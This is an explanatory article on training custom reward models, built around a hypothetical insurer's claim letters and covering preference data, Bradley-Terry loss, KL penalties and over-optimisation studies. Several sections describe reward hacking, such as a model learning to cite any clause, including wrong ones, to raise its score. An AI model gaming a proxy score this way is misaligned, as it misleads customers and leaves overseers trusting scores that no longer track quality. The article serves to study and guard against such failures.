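# Custom reward models for organisations, and the risk of rewarding proxies

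## How an organisation's standards become a training score

A custom reward model is a model that an organisation trains to score a language model's responses against the organisation's own standards. Developers of general-purpose language models train them on human judgements of quality, but those judgements come from the developer's labellers, and a bank or a law firm may want something different. If the organisation can express what it wants as a number, called the reward, it can train a language model to raise that number. The reward can come from a reward model, a written list of criteria, a computer program or records of what customers did.

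The intended standard is the judgement that an organisation's own experts would reach about a response if they had enough time, which they rarely have. A reward is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for that standard. In a guide for companies, the chip maker NVIDIA reports that training one of its models, Nemotron 3 Super, generated about 1.2 million attempts at tasks. No team of experts can read that many, so a faster method has to produce the reward, and training can then raise the reward without improving the work.

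### An insurer's claim letters

A hypothetical insurer wants a language model to draft letters to customers who have made a claim. The letters should be accurate, cite the clause of the insurance contract that decides the claim, and promise nothing the insurer does not owe. This task is close to real practice. *How Allstate’s CIO is leaning on gen AI to make insurance policy* (Kell, 2025) reported that all 14,000 people who investigate claims at the US insurer Allstate used a generative AI tool, which helped take jargon out of the company's 50,000 daily messages to customers and make them more empathetic. Futurism's *Claim Denied* gives a narrower account from an Allstate spokesperson, who said that employees draft and send every customer email and may choose to use AI tools to make it clearer.

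In the United States, the law also covers part of the insurer's standard. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which state regulators belong, drafts model rules for states to adopt. NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997) forbids an insurer to deny a claim because of a specific provision unless the written denial refers to that provision. NAIC's companion model act (1997) lists failing to promptly give a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of a denial as an unfair practice. Anyone can quickly see whether a letter refers to a provision, but checking whether the explanation is accurate requires the claim file and the contract.

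### What a score adds to prompts and examples

The simplest thing to try is a prompt, which is a written instruction, perhaps with the contract attached. NVIDIA advises companies to start with a prompt when a model fails to follow a format, and to supply documents when it lacks facts. It recommends training when the model keeps making the same mistakes or choosing the wrong strategy, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the hardware used for such training. The insurer can tell a model to "cite the clause that decides the claim", but a model that misreads exclusions will continue to misread them.

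The insurer could also train the model to imitate letters that experienced staff wrote, a method called supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explains why imitation can fall short. The training objective is to make the example text as probable as possible, and it does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. Nothing in the objective makes writing "clause 4.2" instead of "clause 4.3" a worse error than writing "sorry" instead of "regret". The examples will also include some mediocre letters, and the model learns to imitate those too.

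A score can penalise some errors more than others, and it applies to letters that no employee wrote, including the model's own bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained a summarising model to raise the reward model's score. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples were preferred 43 per cent of the time. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. Length here is a surface feature, meaning a property that accompanies quality in the data but isn't itself quality. The result favours scores over examples, but models in 2020 followed instructions much less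 reliably than current ones do, so it doesn't show how well a good prompt alone would now work for the insurer.

### Four sources of a score

The insurer can have the model write two letters for one claim and ask a claims handler to pick the better one. The two letters and the handler's choice form a preference pair. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, to give the preferred letter in each pair the higher score. This method is attractive because handlers can recognise a good letter without having to define one. But it takes many comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 with their study. It also matters who makes the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose summaries pleased the hired labellers but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. In response, they gave their own labellers detailed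 instructions and regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

The insurer can instead write its standard down as a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses, then applies the rubric. The rubric might give four points for naming the clause that decides the claim and two for the correct amount, and take away five for a promise that the contract does not support. The insurer can change the standard by editing a line. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward of this kind inherits the judging model's blind spots and linguistic biases. The judge also cannot check what a response says about clause 4.3 unless its prompt includes the contract.

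A program can check requirements that have definite answers, such as whether the clause number in a letter exists in the customer's contract and whether the amount matches the payment system. If the customer has objected to a denial, it can also check that the letter gives the address and telephone number of the state insurance department, as NAIC's model regulation requires. A program returns the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but each check is narrow. A clause can exist and have nothing to do with the customer's burst pipe, and a letter that cites the right clause by a lucky guess scores as high as one based on careful reading.

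The last source is customer behaviour, which includes ratings, complaints, appeals and repeat enquiries about the same question. Search companies used this kind of evidence long before language models, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their method back to systems that learned to rank search results, some of them from clicks. The evidence is plentiful and comes from the people who actually receive the letters, but those people want to be paid. A letter that promises money the insurer does not owe will please its recipient, and a denial that confidently cites the wrong clause may draw no appeal because the customer believes it.

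An insurer can add these scores together and give partial credit for partial success. NVIDIA recommends starting with a score of 1 or 0 and adding intermediate rewards only where they measure real progress, since too many can teach a model to satisfy the checklist instead of doing the task.

### Four uses of the same score

Training is the most demanding use of the score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the language model being trained is called the policy (unrelated to an insurance policy). A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, which here means writing one letter, including any look-ups in the claim file. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy writes several letters for one claim, the score ranks them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring letters more likely next time. Over thousands of claims,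 these small updates change how the model writes.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when the two models would write the same letters with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities part. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

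where $r(x,y)$ is the score of letter $y$ for claim $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single pattern of response, and it keeps the responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

The trained model's behaviour depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model cites a clause in half of its draft letters for a given claim, and the score is 1 for a letter with a citation and 0 for a letter without. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each letter's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. The share of drafts with a citation then rises to 73 per cent with $\beta = 1$, and to more than 99.9 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how far the policy follows the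 score, whether or not the score is right.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, a method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Training makes the preferred letter more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The reward is implicit in how far the policy's probability for a letter has moved from the starting model's, so a mistaken preference in the pairs still affects the policy.

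The other uses leave the model as it is. In best-of-n, the model writes n letters and the insurer keeps the one with the highest score. When the score is used as a gate, letters that score too low go to a handler instead of being sent. In evaluation, the insurer compares the average scores of the new and old versions of the model on a fixed set of claims. NVIDIA describes evaluations and training environments as two sides of the same system. Using one score for both saves work, but if the model learns to exploit an error in the score during training, the evaluation will count that as progress.

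The harm done by an error in the score depends on how the score is used. Suppose the score overrates letters with a certain fault, and the model currently commits that fault in one letter in a hundred. An evaluation will be slightly off, and a gate will pass the occasional bad letter. Best-of-n is more exposed because it tends to select an overrated letter whenever one is among the candidates, and with sixteen candidates about 15 per cent of claims will have at least one. Training is worse still, because each time the fault turns up it receives a high reward, and the update makes it more common in the next batch of letters. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in general terms: strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

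NVIDIA advises running the reward on 50 to 100 of the model's outputs before training and comparing the scores with one's own judgement. This will catch a badly wrong score but will often miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in one output in a hundred, a sample of 50 will contain no instance of it about 60 per cent of the time, and training can make that fault common.

### When any citation raises the score

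Suppose now that the insurer's handlers compare letters quickly, without opening the contract. They prefer letters that cite a clause, which is sensible because the model writing the letters tends to cite one when it has found the relevant provision. The reward model learns that a citation predicts preference. But because the handlers don't check the citations, the pairs don't teach it to tell the right clause from a wrong one, so it gives a higher score for any citation.

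Whether real reviewers behave like this depends on who they are and what they can look up. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public site where users compare two anonymous answers from models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in their statistical model of the votes). The researchers stress that the analysis is correlational. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, where answers that cited a few well-chosen works often lost to answers with more references.

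Other studies point the other way. In *SciArena* (2025), a comparison site for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of that site's comparisons, made by researchers who had access to the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, while a similar increase in the variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that one citation raised readers' trust, five raised it no further, and random citations lowered it. The voters in these studies differ in expertise as well as in access to sources, so comparing the studies cannot show which of the two matters.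 Still, as a precaution, the insurer can put the contract next to the letters and have handlers read the cited clause before they choose.

Using an LLM judge for the comparison would not remove the problem. Hou and colleagues ran four LLM judges on the same pairs, without giving them access to the sources. All four favoured variety of citations more strongly than people did. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with a 5.2- to 7.5-point higher chance of winning, depending on the judge, compared with 1.8 points for human voters. The effect of citation count varied between judges, and one penalised a higher count by 12.8 points. Changing the judge can therefore change which surface features the policy learns to produce.

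If the insurer trains on its careless comparisons, the model might start citing a clause for every claim, when before it cited one only where the contract was clear. On the 40 harder claims, it might pick the right clause a quarter of the time (the figures are invented).

| Per 100 letters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cite any clause (what the score counts) | 60 | 100 |
| Cite the right clause | 54 | 64 |
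| Cite a wrong clause | 6 | 36 |
| Cite no clause | 40 | 0 |

After training, the score is perfect and ten more customers get the right clause. But 36 letters give a wrong ground for the decision, up from six. Because every letter now cites a clause, a citation no longer gives the insurer any information, and hard cases no longer stand out by the missing clause that would once have prompted a handler to step in. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of the problem on this change. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true aim under the starting policy's behaviour. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation and leave the true aim worse served than at the start.

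This is called reward hacking, where a policy earns high reward by exploiting the gap between the proxy and the intended standard. Reward hacking doesn't require cunning, because updates that favour high-scoring letters are enough to produce it.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the same difficulty in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about the auditing of universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

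*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. So some policy would score better than another on the insurer's proxy and yet write worse letters, however well the insurer designs the score. The theorem does not show that training will arrive at such a policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) states that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the policy trained on it performs well or badly. To find out, the insurer has to check the trained model's letters against the contracts.

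## A reward model for company values: Amazon's 2024 worked example

In May 2024 Dinesh Kumar Subramani, a solutions architect at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published a tutorial on the AWS artificial intelligence blog about training a reward model to reflect a company's values. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Revolutionize Customer Satisfaction with tailored reward models for your business* (2024) reprints the text. Subramani argues that off-the-shelf language models are accurate but rarely fit one organisation's needs and customers. He proposes having people compare responses and training a model to predict their choices, so that its score reflects the organisation's "subjective quality standards".

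### From a ranking to a number

A language model first writes several responses to each of many varied prompts. People then rank the responses to each prompt from favourite to least favourite. At the insurer, a claims handler might read three draft letters about one burst pipe and rank letter B first, A second and C third. That ranking contains three preference pairs: B over A, B over C and A over C. Four letters would give six pairs and ten would give 45, so ranking collects comparisons faster than showing letters two at a time. But the extra pairs aren't independent evidence, because a handler who misreads the claim will get several of them wrong.

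The next step is to alter a small language model so that it outputs a score. A language model normally ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Subramani's code loads OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and gives it a final layer with a single output instead. The rest of the network starts with what it learned from text. Training then adjusts the whole model until it tends to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred.

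To do this, training needs a measure of how wrong a pair of scores is. Subramani's code uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If $r_w$ is the score of the response that won the comparison and $r_l$ the score of the one that lost, the model's predicted probability of that outcome is

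$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

and the loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this loss from maximum likelihood. The best parameters are those that maximise the product of the probabilities the model gives to all the choices people made. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of losses, one for each pair.

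| Score of preferred letter | Score of rejected letter | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 27% | 1.31 |

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength of one minus the predicted preference. The strength is 0.27 if the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, and 0.73 if the scores are reversed. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs that the model still gets wrong. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a mislabelled pair pushes the scores hard in the wrong direction.

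When people disagree about a pair, the average loss is lowest at the score gap that predicts how they split. If 70 of 100 handlers prefer letter B to letter A, that gap is 0.85, which predicts a 70 per cent preference for B. The score is the same whether the other 30 were careless or were the only ones who had read the contract.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists further limits. The basic model doesn't allow ties, so one of two equally good letters must still be marked as better. It also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C. The model then predicts an 88 per cent chance that a handler prefers A to C, although real handlers might well prefer C. It also reduces every quality to one number, so an accurate but cold letter and a warm but vague one can receive the same score. The guide also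 mentions a tendency to overrate longer responses.

### What the demonstration model learned

For the demonstration, Subramani used IMDB film reviews already labelled positive or negative. His code shuffles the positive reviews, pairs one with each negative review, and marks the positive one as chosen and the negative one as rejected. In the sample record, a complaint about a film with "no cogent story" is paired with a fan's praise of the comedy *Mystery Men*. The reviews in a pair are about different films and weren't written in response to a shared prompt, and nobody ranked one against the other. Sentiment distinguishes the chosen texts from the rejected ones, so the model learned to give positive reviews a high score.

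If the insurer ran this code unchanged and scored its letters with the resulting reward model, cheerful letters would probably score highest. A letter that wrongly promises payment could then outscore an accurate denial, which has to tell the customer that the policy does not cover the damage.

The training settings also turn off evaluation. The code makes one pass through the pairs, updating the model after every 64, and then saves it without measuring how often it correctly ranks pairs held out of training. A company would need to measure this before relying on the model's scores.

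Subramani is open about this being a teaching example. He says the method requires a large dataset of prompts with human-ranked responses that reflects the needs of the organisation and its users. He also warns that human feedback is expensive and that the reward model depends on its quality and amount. Film reviews let a reader try the training step without paying anyone, and the same loss works on a company's own pairs. But Subramani offers the method as a way to avoid "intensive, continual human judgement", then concludes that companies should keep retraining with updated rewards. If those rewards come from people, as they do in this method, people will have to keep judging responses.

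The coding has since become easier. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to train a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset in a few lines, so most of the work is now labelling. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AWS launched a different product in December 2025, reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock service. AWS advertises it as needing no large labelled datasets, but customers still have to supply a reward that expresses what they want.

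### Using the score as a gate

Subramani proposes a gate that blocks every response scoring below a chosen threshold. In his example, a chatbot's responses pass through a reward model that the company has trained to recognise toxic or inappropriate content. He does not train the customer-facing model on the score, a step that AWS's *Improving your LLMs with RLHF on Amazon SageMaker* describes as complex and often unstable.

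Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply that threshold. The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for an extra calibration step wherever an application, such as a safety gate, needs real probabilities. The insurer could have handlers mark several hundred scored letters as fit or unfit to send, work out what share were fit at each level of the score, and place the threshold where that share is high enough.

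Scores may also not be comparable across claims if both letters in every pair concern the same claim. Handlers then never compare a letter about a burst pipe with one about a stolen bicycle, so training could raise the scores of all the burst-pipe letters by the same amount without changing the loss. A score of 1.2 might therefore be good for one kind of claim and poor for another. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which only compares letters about one claim, but a gate that applies one threshold to all claims could accept poor letters or reject good ones.

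Comparing responses to different prompts is one way to put their scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement that both responses answer the same prompt. Under its assumptions, responses to different prompts also tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. Subramani's pairing of unrelated reviews was therefore not a mistake in itself, but the demonstration had labels only for sentiment. The insurer could add some comparisons between letters about different claims, provided its handlers can judge which letter answers its own claim better.

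### Labels that express the company's standard

Subramani calls clear labelling guidelines critical, because judgements can become arbitrary without explicit criteria. He suggests criteria such as coherence, relevance, creativity and factual correctness. A company also has to find out which criteria its own experts use, and the experts may not be able to list them when asked.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer and must choose a plan to repair damage they have already done, such as posting a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel. The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and write down what they liked and disliked about each. From 40 such responses they drew eight criteria, including focus, speed, likelihood of success and avoidance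 of new harm, and wrote a definition of each. They then recruited 230 people, who scored both plans in a pair from 1 to 5 on every criterion, chose an overall winner and briefly explained their choice.

The insurer could do the same with a few dozen pairs of letters before it writes its guidelines. The written reasons are worth the extra time because they would reveal problems that the choices alone would not, such as handlers rewarding any citation of a clause without checking it.

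The next requirement is to measure whether the experts agree. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 pairs and had two people independently rate 130 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study it was 0.15. If raters picked the first and second plan equally often, they agreed on only about 57.5 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On the same assumption, the 77 per cent agreement between labellers and researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study corresponds to a kappa of 0.54.

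Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to people weighing speed, thoroughness and user choice differently, not to a flaw in the method. That may be right, but haste, unclear guidelines or a lack of expertise would also lower kappa, and a single figure can't separate these causes. The insurer can separate some of them by giving each handler a few of the same pairs again some weeks later. Handlers who contradict their earlier choices probably need clearer guidelines or more time, while those who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other are applying different standards.

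People often apply different standards where taste is involved. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday subjects from LMArena, a public site where users compare responses from two models. Users had picked a winner in 78.8 per cent of them, but two annotators who reviewed a sample of 50 found both responses acceptable in over 92 per cent. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4o propose reasons for preferring each response, and the kinds of reasons were much the same for winners and losers. Some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. Seven existing reward models, given no statement of what the user wanted, predicted users' choices with an average accuracy of only 60 to 69 per cent.

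How the insurer should handle a disagreement depends on what the handlers disagree about. Subramani recommends collecting feedback from a diverse crowd, which suits questions of tone. But if a pair depends on whether clause 4.2 covers a burst pipe, it should go to a specialist, because that question has a correct answer and three hurried handlers can outvote the one who knows it. Sometimes handlers differ because the company has never decided the matter, such as whether a denial should open with an apology. A manager can then decide, add the decision to the guidelines and have the affected pairs relabelled. Where tastes simply differ, the insurer can leave the conflicting labels in the data. Bradley-Terry training will turn them into small score gaps, so the score will have little influence on that feature.

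The guidelines will also change, and Subramani advises companies to retrain when their priorities change. Suppose the insurer's lawyers decide that denials must no longer include an apology. Thousands of older pairs may then have the wrong label, and adding a few hundred new ones won't cancel them out. If the insurer stores every pair with its date and the version of the guidelines in force, it can find the pairs that need relabelling, but without that record it may have to start again.

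### Training on a company's own preferences

Even a large company will have far fewer comparisons than the developer of a general-purpose model. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this problem. Its design differs from those of Li and Jia in both scale and the source of its labels.

| | Source of the preferences | Custom comparisons | Reward model |
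|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | ChatGPT playing four professional roles | 52,000 | 7 billion parameters |
| Jia and colleagues | LMArena votes, with criteria from GPT-4o | 10,794 | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Li and colleagues | 230 recruited raters | 1,130 | 0.6 billion parameters |

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, asked whether a model could learn custom preferences without forgetting general ones. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 queries as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. In the business dataset, the manager's answer to each query counted as better than the other three, and the other roles' datasets worked the same way. The researchers then compared training a language model directly on these custom pairs with training it first on about 91,000 public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then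 on the custom pairs.

The general stage raised average accuracy on the custom preferences from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent, and accuracy for the business role from 72.3 to 78.2 per cent. Custom training still eroded the general preferences, so the researchers added a second term to the loss, which trains the model to predict the text of the preferred response as well as to score it. With a weight of 0.1, this term preserved much more of the general ability and lowered custom accuracy by only 0.2 points. The drop was noticeably larger with a weight of 1. The general ability matters to the insurer because its own pairs will rarely include an insulting letter, and a reward model that had lost this ability might not give one a low score.

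The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about real expertise, because no person chose between the answers, and a poet and a manager differ in vocabulary as well as judgement. A model can score well by recognising the role, without learning to tell a good manager's answer from a mediocre one. The finding that general training helps is more likely to apply to a company than the 83 per cent figure.

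Li and colleagues used far fewer judgements, and theirs came from humans. They trained their reward model on 90 per cent of the 1,130 pairs and used the rest to decide which version of the model to keep. Training took 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, using SageMaker, the same Amazon service that Subramani's tutorial uses. They used the reward model's score for best-of-n, not to train the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote ten recovery plans for each incident, and the reward model picked the one for the agent to follow.

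The researchers compared this system with two others on 50 simulated incidents. In the first, GPT-4.1 picked the plan using the eight written criteria as a rubric. In the second, the agent worked without plan selection. People judged the agents' complete attempts, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices estimated a 67 per cent preference for the reward model's system over the plain agent. The rubric system was preferred to the plain agent 61 per cent of the time. The comparison did not include a system that picked one of the ten plans at random, so part of the gain over the plain agent may come from having a written plan at all.

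The comparison with the rubric matters more for a company deciding whether to pay for labels. People preferred the reward model's system to the rubric's system 56.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose the rubric's system 59.8 per cent of the time, though it may have favoured plans it had selected itself. Both differences fall within the margin of error, so the study does not show that a reward model trained on 1,130 labelled pairs works better than a well-written list of criteria.

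Li and colleagues offer a reason why labels might have an advantage. Their raters weighted the criteria differently in different situations, giving more weight to communication and respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental-health support, and to speed in scenarios about routing city traffic. A reward model can learn these shifts from examples, whereas GPT-4.1 had to infer the weights because the rubric didn't specify them. The insurer's handlers might similarly care more about warmth after a death than after a cracked windscreen.

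Jia and colleagues instead built a reward model that takes the standard as an input. Given a written criterion, a query and two responses, it estimates which response fits the criterion better. To build the training data, they had GPT-4o write two sets of criteria for each pair of responses, one favouring each response. Each comparison thus appeared twice with opposite labels. For example, the longer response might win on depth of analysis and the shorter on concision. The model had to use the criterion, because a fixed preference could not predict both labels.

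Their 4-billion-parameter version chose correctly about 97 per cent of the time on topics and types of criteria it had not been trained on, against about 92 per cent for GPT-4.1 with the same criteria in its prompt. On new topics, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 89.3 per cent when the criterion went against the original user's choice, while the trained model's stayed at about 97. That difference would matter to an organisation whose standard departs from popular taste. Changing the criterion also changed the results considerably. When the researchers used the model to rank 12 language models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for in-depth analysis and last for concision.

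With this design, the insurer would only need to edit the text when its policy changed, not relabel old pairs. But the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter version was close to guessing on new types of criteria. The successful 4-billion-parameter version has to see two responses together, so it can choose between two letters but can't give a single letter a score that a gate could use. When the researchers trained the same model with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that it scored each response separately, average accuracy across their tests fell from about 95 to 71 per cent.

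The 97 per cent figure also measures agreement with GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote each criterion after seeing both responses, in order to tell them apart, and the criterion alone determined the correct answer. A company's guidelines are harder to apply because the company writes them before the letters exist, and two letters may satisfy them equally well. The insurer would have to give the model its own guidelines and check the model's choices against those of handlers who had read the contract.

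## How far a reward model's score can be pushed before quality falls

A reward model may predict handlers' choices well and still give high scores to poor outputs when an optimiser selects hard for its score. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where quality, judged by the intended standard, stops improving. Finding that point requires repeated measurements of both score and quality, and measuring quality normally requires people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the need for human judges by using a synthetic experiment, and later studies have adopted its design.

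### A reward model in place of people

The OpenAI researchers started with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the insurer's case, the gold model corresponds to a claims specialist with unlimited time, and a proxy to the reward model trained on her choices.

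Because the gold model could score any response at almost no expense, the researchers could track the gold score while optimising against a proxy. They optimised with best-of-n, using up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and with reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for a single prompt are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only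 in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, as its score for the pothole answer shows. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues say that it leaves out any further gap between the labels and what people want.

### Where the curve peaks

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the average gold score $R$, which they set to zero for the starting policy:

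$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ reflects how much real quality the optimiser gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

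For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values invented for illustration.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is broad. Sixteen samples already give 90 per cent of the greatest possible gain, and getting the remaining tenth takes 147, about nine times as many. If the insurer is unsure where its own peak lies, it will lose little by stopping early. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, because it rises both before and after it.

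A KL limit that suits best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's responses, so its KL divergence grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore used far more KL for the same improvement, although it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

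Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described these results well.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of each extra proxy point that is real then equals

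$$\frac{\text{variance of gold score}}{\text{variance of gold score} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is luck rather than real improvement. The insurer's letters would improve less than the score suggested, but a higher score would still mean better letters on average.

Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the fall in quality comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. They give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the optimiser will then produce answers well past the length at which longer was better. The insurer's reward model might similarly learn to score a letter higher for a sympathetic sentence, and training might then produce letters made up mostly of such sentences.

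### Reward-model size and the number of labels

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. With the same amount of data, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make the gold score peak earlier. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less.

The results on data matter more to a company, which usually has too few labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. A reward model that always predicts 50 per cent has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

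The 1,130 pairs that Li and colleagues collected for their computer-repair agents would fall below this threshold. But the threshold comes from GPT-3 models given a broad mix of instructions, and a newer model may need fewer pairs for one narrow task. Li and colleagues also used only best-of-ten sampling, which is mild optimisation.

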